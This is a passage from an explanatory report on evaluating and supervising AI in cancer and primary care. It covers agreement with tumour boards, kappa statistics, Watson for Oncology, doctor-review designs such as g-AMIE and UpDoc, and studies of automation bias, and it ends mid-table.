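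These numbers should be read with caution. The paper describes two versions of the system without the governor, which made harmful recommendations at rates of 11.7% and 6.8%. With the governor, the rate was 7.8 percentage points lower than in the first version but only 2.9 points lower than in the second, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Several of its references also do not match the statements they accompany, and none of its six authors lists an affiliation with a hospital or medical school. The design is worth knowing about, but a hospital would need much better evidence that it works.

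### Comparisons with real boards

Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, found 31 studies that compared language models with human consensus or guidelines. One of the broader comparisons since then comes from a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India. Its tumour board and ChatGPT assessed the same 106 cases, covering 21 tumour sites, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*

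They agreed fully on the main question in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. Researchers gave two points for full agreement and one for partial agreement. The average depended on the kind of decision:

| Decision | Average, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Aim of treatment, such as cure or relief | 1.74 |
| Radiotherapy | 1.68 |
| Surgery | 1.55 |
| Drug treatment | 1.40 |
| Further diagnostic tests | 1.39 |

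Agreeing that a patient can still be cured is easier than agreeing on which drugs to use. Where ChatGPT and the board partly agreed, the investigators preferred ChatGPT's recommendation in about 21 cases and the board's in about 14. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers used either GPT-4 or GPT-5, so the overall result does not describe either model alone.

A smaller study, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, also found that models matched doctors more often on the aim of treatment than on its details. A tumor board discussed 17 patients as usual and then read the suggestions of two models running on local computers. In 16 cases, gemma-3-12b matched the board's decision on whether to aim for a cure, but it named the same first treatment in only 6. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, matched the board on the aim in 10 cases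 and on the first treatment in 7.

The board changed its recommendation for one patient because a model flagged a follow-up examination that nobody had done. This was the software's most useful contribution, but it would have counted as a failure in a simple tally of agreement.

OpenTumorBoard allows comparisons with real tumor boards on a larger scale. Li and colleagues collected 611 cases from 219 board meetings on YouTube and used 184 of the cases to test 14 language models. Each model received the case summary and slides, wrote a simulated discussion among specialists and reached a conclusion. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 2.78 out of 5 for agreement with the real board. In an easier task, models answered individual questions that specialists had faced in the meetings, and the best score was 3.43.

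The models did especially badly at suggesting clinical trials. Even the best model on the question task made unsupported claims in 31.5% of those answers, compared with 11.8% overall. A patient could lose time pursuing a trial that does not exist or would not accept them.

Another language model did the scoring, and Li and colleagues have not yet checked its scores against doctors' judgements. Three doctors checked the reference answers for 15 cases and found that the conclusions faithfully reflected the meetings. Boards that publish their meetings may choose unusual or instructive cases, which would make the test harder than everyday work.

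### Why agreement does not prove that a recommendation is good

A tumour board's decision depends partly on who its members are. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* warns that its results reflect the composition and habits of one board. If two boards would treat the same patient differently, the software's recommendation cannot match both.

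More than one treatment may also be acceptable. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* found agreement of roughly 60% to 70% for cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, and cautions that the remaining recommendations were not necessarily wrong. TumorBoard's scoring handles this better because it credits any option the reviewers had accepted in advance.

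The software may not receive important information about a patient. For example, an 84-year-old woman who can barely climb stairs might tell her nurse that she does not want chemotherapy. The nurse tells the board, which recommends treating her symptoms. The software receives only her scans and pathology report, so it recommends chemotherapy, which the guideline recommends for fitter patients. Adding her frailty and wishes to the software's input might remove the disagreement. If the nurse had missed the meeting, the board and the software might have agreed on a treatment she would refuse.

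Judging a model by its agreement with the tumour board can also penalise caution. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one of two models agreed substantially with the board, while the other was more cautious and agreed less. The agreement rate cannot show whether the second model was too cautious or was right that some records were incomplete.

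High agreement is still useful evidence, because software that often contradicts experienced specialists on simple cases probably has a serious fault. But each disagreement needs review by doctors who have the full record and do not know which recommendation came from the software.

### Allowing for agreement by chance

Some agreement occurs by chance, especially when one treatment is very common. In the study of liver, pancreas and bile duct cancers, chemotherapy made up 77 of the board's 107 decisions, so a program that recommended chemotherapy to everyone would have agreed with the board 72% of the time without looking at any records.

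Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose that a board and a program each recommend chemotherapy for 72 of 100 patients, as follows:

| | Program: chemotherapy | Program: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: chemotherapy | 60 | 12 | 72 |
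| Board: something else | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 16 patients, or 76%. If both had handed out their recommendations at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on chemotherapy for 0.72 × 0.72 = 52% of patients and on something else for 0.28 × 0.28 = 8%. Chance agreement is therefore about 60%, and

κ = (0.76 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.40

The program that always recommends chemotherapy has observed and chance agreement of 72% each, so its kappa is 0. Its observed agreement is only four percentage points lower than that of the other program, which distinguishes between patients.

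Results can rank differently by kappa than by raw agreement. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* cites a study of 103 kidney cancer cases in which a language model agreed with the board 62.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. That kappa is slightly higher than the invented program's above, despite much lower raw agreement, because the decisions were more varied. When Li and colleagues had people check their data, the checkers agreed 93.4% of the time about slides, with a kappa of only 0.526, but 85.3% of the time about speakers' roles, with a kappa of 0.820.

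The basic version of kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, so recommending a slightly different drug combination counts the same as recommending surgery for a dying patient. A weighted kappa can count small disagreements less than large ones, but somebody has to decide how much weight each one gets. Neither version measures whether the board or the software was right.

### Watson for Oncology

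Hospitals encountered many of these problems with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which several Asian countries were testing in 2016 and 2017. Watson sorted a patient's treatment options into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*).

Its agreement with boards varied by country. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites agreement rates for breast cancer of 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in an early study in Thailand. For lung cancer, the rates in all three countries were above 90%. Regional guidelines explained many of the differences in Thailand, and cost was the main reason for disagreement in China.

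The way researchers counted agreement also raised Watson's scores. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted the board's choice as a match if Watson had put it in either of the top two categories. A board could count as agreeing with Watson even if it chose a treatment that Watson had not recommended first. Another early program, for lung cancer, matched the recorded treatment exactly in 57% of cases, but counting partial matches raised the figure to 79%, according to *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*.

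Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, also looked at the prognosis of patients with stomach cancer. Survival matters more to patients than whether the software and the board agree, but survival differences are hard to interpret here. If boards depart from the software's advice mainly for frail patients, those patients will do worse regardless of which recommendation was better.

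Newer systems can handle regional guidelines more easily. In Ferber's design, a hospital can replace the documents that the agent searches without retraining the language model. There is some evidence that access to guidelines helps. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, a general model with access to guidelines agreed with the board more than a medical model without them, although the two models also differed in other ways.

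Cost remains a problem unless the hospital gives the system information on which drugs are available and who pays for them. Zhang and colleagues tested OMGs only in China and warn that it may perform differently where guidelines and drug coverage differ. Researchers still rely heavily on agreement with tumor boards to judge these systems, as they did with Watson.

### The Oxford pilot

In December 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) announced a pilot of TrustedMDT that will also study how a board works with the software. The system has one agent to summarise the patient's record, one to determine the cancer's stage and one to draft a treatment plan. The planning agent uses American and European guidelines, according to *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University*. Board members can question the system and add information through Microsoft Teams, which they already use in meetings.

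One reason to try AI in tumor boards is their lack of time. The University of Oxford cites a Cancer Research UK review which found that boards often have less than two minutes to discuss a patient, and that they postpone 7% of cases because information is missing. A good AI summary of the case could help with both problems, even if the board ignored the proposed treatment. With so little time, though, members might accept a wrong proposal too readily.

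The pilot has approval for two phases. In the first, researchers compare the system's output with expert decisions on anonymous cases and ask doctors which they prefer. In the second, clinicians from Oxford University Hospitals use it in simulated meetings, so it will not affect any patient's treatment. *The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, 2025) sets out the protocol, but the team has not yet announced results. The university expects to need further studies before it can consider the system safe enough for clinical use.

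## Placing a doctor's decision between the agent and the patient

When Oxford clinicians try TrustedMDT in simulated meetings, they will see its draft plan before anyone acts on it. A hospital can also have a doctor watch an agent while it talks to the patient, approve only its prescriptions and orders, or check some of its cases afterwards. These arrangements take different amounts of the doctor's time and let different errors through. Most examples come from primary care and diabetes, but a cancer clinic would face the same choices.

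### Four forms of supervision

Under live supervision, a doctor follows the conversation as it happens and can step in. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot called Mo on the telehealth platform Alan Health. A general practitioner has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. A patient could still read a wrong reply before the doctor reviews it.

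In asynchronous review, the doctor checks and authorises the agent's proposal after the agent has finished and before the patient receives it. The patient and the doctor do not have to be available at the same time.

Doctors already commonly sign off on selected actions by human colleagues. Some clinics require a doctor to co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that a nurse practitioner or junior doctor proposes. Some agreements also let a physician audit a sample of a nurse practitioner's records afterwards.

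| | What the doctor sees | What the doctor can stop | Doctor's time | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | The conversation as it happens | The rest of the conversation | At least as long as the conversation | Wrong replies the patient has already read, and facts missing from the conversation |
| Asynchronous review | The transcript, a note and the draft advice | All advice, before the patient receives it | About 60% of a text consultation in one study | Questions the agent never asked, and delays in urgent cases |
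| Sign-off on selected actions | The proposed prescription, test or referral | Only those actions | Short if the doctor checks only the order | Bad advice that needs no order, and orders the agent never proposed |
| Sample checked afterwards | Some finished cases | Nothing in those cases, only future use | A full review of each sampled case | Every error, until an audit finds the pattern |

Sign-off may not catch an agent's omissions, which is a weakness that matters in cancer care. A doctor can refuse to sign an order for a biopsy that the agent wrongly proposes, but if the agent wrongly leaves a biopsy out, there is no order to sign and the doctor may never look at the case.

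Audits miss most individual errors. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor checks 50 cases chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the ten mistakes is about 40%. An audit of this size could reveal a common fault but would often miss a rare one.

Some systems reduce the work by deferring only some questions to people. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India. When it cannot answer one, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This saves the midwives time, but they do not see the questions that ASHABot answers confidently but wrongly.

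### How g-AMIE separates the interview from the advice

Google built guardrailed-AMIE, or g-AMIE, to test asynchronous review. This version of AMIE interviews the patient but leaves all individual advice to a doctor. Vedadi and colleagues define such advice as a diagnosis for the patient, or a recommendation for, for example, a drug, test, referral or lifestyle change.

Three agents built on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash share the work. The dialogue agent takes a general history, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to distinguish between them. It does not show the patient this list. At the end it summarises what the patient has told it, asks for corrections and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.

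The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains individual advice, the agent makes up to three attempts to rewrite it. The team added this separate check because a model trained to be helpful may offer a diagnosis when a worried patient asks for one. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

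What counts as individual advice is not always clear. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed 80% of the time. The model matched the reference labels in 96% of cases, but that result probably makes the task look easier than it is, because the team based those labels on the two students who agreed most often.

The third agent writes a note in the SOAP format, which doctors already use. It has four sections: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan (next steps). The agent writes the first two sections from the conversation, uses them to write the other two, and then drafts a message to the patient. It must enter "N/A" in any field the conversation gave no information about. For example, if a woman reported a breast lump, a reviewer could see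 from the "N/A" that nobody had examined it.

Ten physicians helped design the review screen. It shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and then either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient.

Doctors who used the screen wanted more choices, such as calling the patient, scheduling a test or arranging emergency care. The emergency option is important because g-AMIE is not allowed to recommend a referral by itself, so a clinic that used it would need a quick way to reach patients who cannot wait for a review.

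### The trial with 60 simulated cases

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement in a randomised trial with actors as patients. The actors played each of 60 scenarios three times in typed conversations, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE against giving individual advice and write the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians graded the results.

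The last row of the table is calculated from the study's figures.

| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message authorised, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered facts | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
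| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The comparison with clinicians is weak evidence of how they perform in their ordinary work, because physicians usually discuss diagnoses as they ask questions and none of the participants had trained for this task. Stutz and Harris (2025) write in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the design probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly.

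The reviewers' results matter more for supervision. Their edits to g-AMIE's notes improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. This may be partly because a good note has more room to get worse than a poor one. The reviewers and graders may also have had different purposes, since some reviewers edited the notes with billing or other doctors in mind.

The reviewers' edits still consistently corrected invented facts, according to the team's reading of the notes, and improved the recommendations for follow-up. Reviewers also spent effort shortening g-AMIE's long notes, which did little for the diagnosis.

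The independent physicians judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% of cases, they thought the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately. The high authorisation rate is therefore weak evidence that the messages were right. One recurring fault was not sending a patient for more urgent care when the scenario required it. Reviewers often added such advice, but they missed some cases.

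Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation took physicians in an earlier AMIE study. Differences in cases or doctors between the two studies may have affected this figure. Reviewers said that editing was mentally demanding.

Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company Alphabet, list other limits. Actors cannot fully replace patients, the 60 cases do not represent a normal clinic, and only one person judged whether each interview contained individual advice. The reviewers also had no specific training, and the team expects training would improve the results.

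### Live supervision at a Boston clinic

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tried AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The study had no comparison group.

Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses before any doctor had approved them. It presented these as topics to discuss at the appointment. A board-certified physician watched every conversation by video call and screen sharing, with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

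- The patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation was causing the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment to read the transcripts and check that the supervision worked, then continued without making changes.

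The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations but made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

A second doctor saw the patient at the appointment and was supposed to read the transcript and a summary first. In 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors returned, they said they had not had a chance to. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store and email each transcript. When a trainee saw the patient, only the trainee received the transcript, although a senior doctor had to oversee the final plan.

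#### Diagnoses and treatment plans

Three physicians established the final diagnoses from the patients' records eight weeks after the appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%).

A test had confirmed the diagnosis for only 46 of these patients. For the other 52, the reference standard was a doctor's judgement, and many of those doctors had read AMIE's suggestions beforehand. If the suggestions influenced them, their agreement with AMIE would make it look more accurate than it was. AMIE did somewhat better among these 52 patients, but the difference was not significant.

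Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. For example, a doctor who can examine a patient's abdomen may be able to rule out conditions for which AMIE would order a scan.

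The doctors could examine the patient, open the medical record and, in most cases, read the AMIE transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this limited information led AMIE to consider more diagnoses and propose more tests. It might do better with more information, but its plans in this study would have cost the clinic more money and taken more of the patients' time. The team kept these plans for research and did not show them to the patients or their doctors.

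#### What zero stops can show

Zero stops in 100 conversations does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each conversation has a probability p of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%. In general, after n cases without an event, the upper 95% bound on the event's rate is about

3 / n

This is known as the rule of three. For the Boston study it gives 3 / 100, so the data are compatible with a true rate of up to about one stop in 33 conversations. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. At a 3% rate, using AMIE before every visit would have led to about 44 stops.

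Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop. By the same rule, if a doctor audits 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no serious error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%.

The bound applies only to similar patients under similar conditions. The clinic had excluded people who needed emergency care, were pregnant or wanted help with their mental health. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they wrote. Another 14 people started but did not finish, mostly because of technical problems or departures from the protocol. Two of them were found during the chat to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern.

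Stops are also much rarer than errors. The supervisors spoke up in three conversations, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%. Neither count includes mistakes that no supervisor noticed.

### An agent confined to a clinician's plan

A doctor can also make the decision in advance by setting rules that the software must follow. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, works this way. According to its clearance summary (FDA, 2025), a clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rules for changing the dose. The patient then types or says their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and the app uses the clinician's rules to calculate the next dose.

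Between visits, the app can change the dose by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit. It can raise the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. It can lower the dose daily, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

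The 20% limit would not be enough without a maximum dose, because the dose could keep rising with each increase. A plan could allow three 20% increases in roughly a week, which would take a patient from 20 units to about 35.

The app, like an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose, depends on quick feedback from blood sugar readings, whereas a scan may take weeks to show whether chemotherapy is working.

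#### The clearance and the company's description

In its announcement, the company calls the app the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models (UpDoc, 2026). The FDA's clearance summary refers to a "Conversation Service" that collects information and a "Clinical Service", but never mentions a language model. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* allows certain later changes only if the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose.

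The law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*, describes a design that fits these documents, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. But after UpDoc's announcement, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. The department may not count a device as enabled by generative AI if its language model only handles conversation, but it has not explained the discrepancy.

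The announcement may instead have concerned a newer clearance, a possibility that Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) raised the same day. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, published later, links the announcement to the December 2025 clearance.

The company also describes the platform doing more than the FDA reviewed. In its example, the platform detects that a patient's blood sugar is drifting, adjusts the insulin within approved limits, triggers a follow-up test and records everything in the patient's file. The clearance covers the insulin adjustment but not ordering laboratory tests. Some of the other functions may not need clearance, but then the clearance is not evidence that they work.

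UpDoc's announcement cites a clinical trial at Stanford, but the FDA's summary states that the company did no clinical testing for the clearance. According to Innolitics, the Stanford trial ended in 2022 and tested a voice assistant for insulin, and the company did not publicly mention using large language models until 2024. The trial may support the general approach, but it does not show how accurately the current app understands patients.

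That accuracy matters because a fixed algorithm can still give a dangerous dose if it receives the wrong number. If a patient says "one eighteen" and the app records 180, the algorithm would treat a normal blood sugar level as high and could raise the dose. Reading the number back and asking the patient to confirm it would catch many such errors.

### What a reviewer needs

For example, a tissue slide suggests that a man with bowel cancer has a BRAF mutation. An agent proposes the drug combination for that mutation, and an oncologist has to decide whether to authorise it.

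The oncologist needs to see the source evidence as well as the agent's summary, so the slide, the original pathology report and the guideline passage should be easy to open. In the g-AMIE trial, one note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and included an argument that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. The note made sense by itself, so a reader could find the error only by checking the transcript. A list of documents that the agent did not open would also help the oncologist look for omissions.

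The proposal should also state what is uncertain. A confidence percentage from the language model may not help, because in the Boston study AMIE's confidence rose during the conversations but was unrelated to whether it was right. It would be more useful to tell the oncologist that the mutation result comes from a detector, that nobody has done the laboratory test, and that a negative test would change the treatment.

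She also needs enough time to read this material and form her own view. A rushed reviewer has little protection against automation bias, and may approve a plan because it is well written. A hospital could ask her to record her preferred treatment before the screen shows the agent's. This would take longer, and the hospital should test whether it leads to better decisions.

The doctor should be able, in practice, to reject the plan, order the missing test, ask a colleague or see the patient. If the clinic has no free appointments, refusing the plan creates a problem, so she will feel pressure to approve it. The hospital should also send the evidence to the person who makes the final decision, which did not always happen in Boston.

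Finally, the program needs a checkpoint before any irreversible action. The agent can search the record and draft a plan without permission, because the oncologist can discard the draft. But the agent should be unable to send a chemotherapy order or tell the man that his cancer has spread until she approves. An instruction to wait is not enough, because the model may not follow it. Her approval should apply only to the version she read, so that any later change to the drug or dose sends the order back to her.

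### How many cases one doctor can review

The g-AMIE trial reports review time only as a share of a full consultation, so working out a daily number requires an assumption about how long a consultation takes. Let c be that time in minutes, and r the share of patients whom the doctor decides to see after all. If seeing a patient takes as long as an ordinary consultation, the average time per case is

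0.6 × c + r × c

In the trial, reviewers declined to authorise g-AMIE's message in 6.7% of cases. With that value for r, each case takes two-thirds of a consultation, and a doctor can deal with 1.5 times as many patients. For a working day with six hours for patients, this gives:

| Assumed length of a consultation | Length of a review | Consultations per day | Cases per day with review |
|---|---|---|---|
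| 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 36 | 54 |
| 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 18 | 27 |
| 30 minutes | 18 minutes | 12 | 18 |

A doctor who reviews 27 cases would see about two of those patients in person, so the clinic has to keep two appointments free. If the doctor needed to see 40% of patients, reviewing would save no time.

These figures are better read as an upper limit than as a target. Reviewers in the trial worked at this pace, and the graders found only half of their decisions appropriate. More careful reviews would take longer, and if the share of follow-up consultations stayed the same, the saving would disappear once a review took 93% as long as a consultation.

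Live supervision takes more of a doctor's time than an ordinary consultation if the chat is equally long. With a 20-minute chat and an assumed 5 minutes for the conversation afterwards, a supervisor could cover 14 patients in six hours, compared with 18 in ordinary 20-minute consultations. In Boston, each patient then saw another doctor as well. Supervisors there noted that older patients often took longer, because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. This supervision can make sense when a hospital first tests an agent, but it would not relieve a shortage of doctors.

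Cancer plans would probably take longer to review than these simulated consultations. Ferber's agent gave about 13 citations per patient, so checking them at one minute each would take about 13 minutes. Looking for anything the agent left out would take the oncologist more time. Tumour boards seldom have that long for a patient, so a hospital would have to give someone time to do this work before the meeting.

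## How well doctors catch the system's mistakes

A doctor who reviews the output of a detector or an agent makes it safer only by noticing its errors. For missed cancers, a short formula shows how much depends on this:

chance that both miss a cancer = chance that the AI misses it × chance that the doctor misses it when the AI has

Suppose a detector misses 20% of cancers and a radiologist overlooks 25% of those. Together they miss 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 50 of every 1,000 cancers. If the radiologist starts to rely on the detector and overlooks 60% of the cancers it misses, together they miss 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or 120 of every 1,000, although the detector has not changed.

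To use this formula, a hospital needs to know how often its radiologists, while using the software, miss the tumours that the software misses. Their usual miss rate is the wrong number because those tumours are often hard for people to see too.

### Tumours without a mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial detector made by Lunit. The researchers deliberately included many of the detector's errors. The detector had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

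The readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the detector had missed when they worked without AI, but only 39% when they worked with it. The second factor in the formula therefore rose from 0.29 to 0.61, close to its value in the invented example. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

Wrong marks did less harm than missing ones. Among healthy women whose mammograms the detector had marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram, on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm without AI and only two did with it. The detector had marked three areas but scored them only 10 to 35 out of 100. The readers may have taken a low score, like a missing mark, as a sign that nothing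 was wrong, which would help healthy women but harm those with cancer.

Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes and found that, on cancers the detector had missed, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. They may have searched slightly less thoroughly with AI, but a 6% difference hardly explains a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have seen the tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

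An earlier experiment used invented suggestions. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

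| Experience | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, experts were as likely as trainees to follow a suggestion that wrongly downgraded a finding. In screening, following such a suggestion can give the all-clear to a patient who would otherwise have been recalled.

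When the answer is a number, advice can also pull a doctor part of the way. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and at least two weeks later with AI. The AI improved the estimates overall, but experts also gave up correct estimates for wrong ones, at a rate of about 7%. A common measure of this pull is

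weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI suggests 50% and the pathologist settles on 40%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. Averaging the two estimates is sensible if both are equally reliable, but it does harm when the AI is far off. People generally move about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In the colleagues' own experiment, experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Time pressure increased the AI's influence and made the resulting errors larger, though no more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

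### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice that half of the physicians received for three of the cases.

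Physicians who received the original advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the three with errors must have been about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

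The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have without AI. Half of the cases also had planted errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

People follow bad advice from other people too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI. Telling doctors to be suspicious of computers may do little if the main difficulty is rejecting plausible advice from any source.

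The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Doctors would probably also correct fewer errors if they could approve a plan with one click but had to fill in a form to reject it. Allan Tucker of Brunel University says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that agreeing with the AI can seem safer, because a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision.

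### Ignoring correct advice

The formula at the start assumes that the doctor accepts every correct flag. Real doctors do not, so a fuller version is

share of cancers missed = m × d + (1 − m) × q

where m is the chance that the AI misses the cancer, d the chance that the doctor misses it too, and q the chance that the doctor dismisses a correct flag. With m = 0.20, d = 0.25 and q = 0.05, the pair misses 0.05 + 0.04 = 9% of cancers. Dismissing only one correct flag in 20 nearly doubles the misses, because the AI flags most of the cancers. This happened in the NHS reading study of Google's detector, when arbitrators overruled some of its correct recalls.

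The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment on how professional radiologists use AI predictions when reading chest X-rays. Access to the predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. The team concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it would usually be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than to both.

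Physicians have had similar difficulty with chatbots. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 physicians, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning scores. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources. Some physicians may have rejected good suggestions, and others may have asked questions too narrow to get any.

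A later trial by members of the same team had a better result. In it, 92 physicians made decisions about tests and treatment, which often have no single right answer. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that physicians with a chatbot scored significantly higher than those without one and about as high as the chatbot alone. Their answers also carried less risk of mild to moderate harm (3.7% against 5.3%), while the risk of severe harm was nearly the same. They spent almost two minutes longer on each case, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra thought.

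### When a doctor makes the AI's answer worse

A doctor improves on the AI's answers only by correcting more of them than he or she spoils. Take a doctor who rejects 10% of correct answers and corrects half of the wrong ones:

| In 100 cases | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
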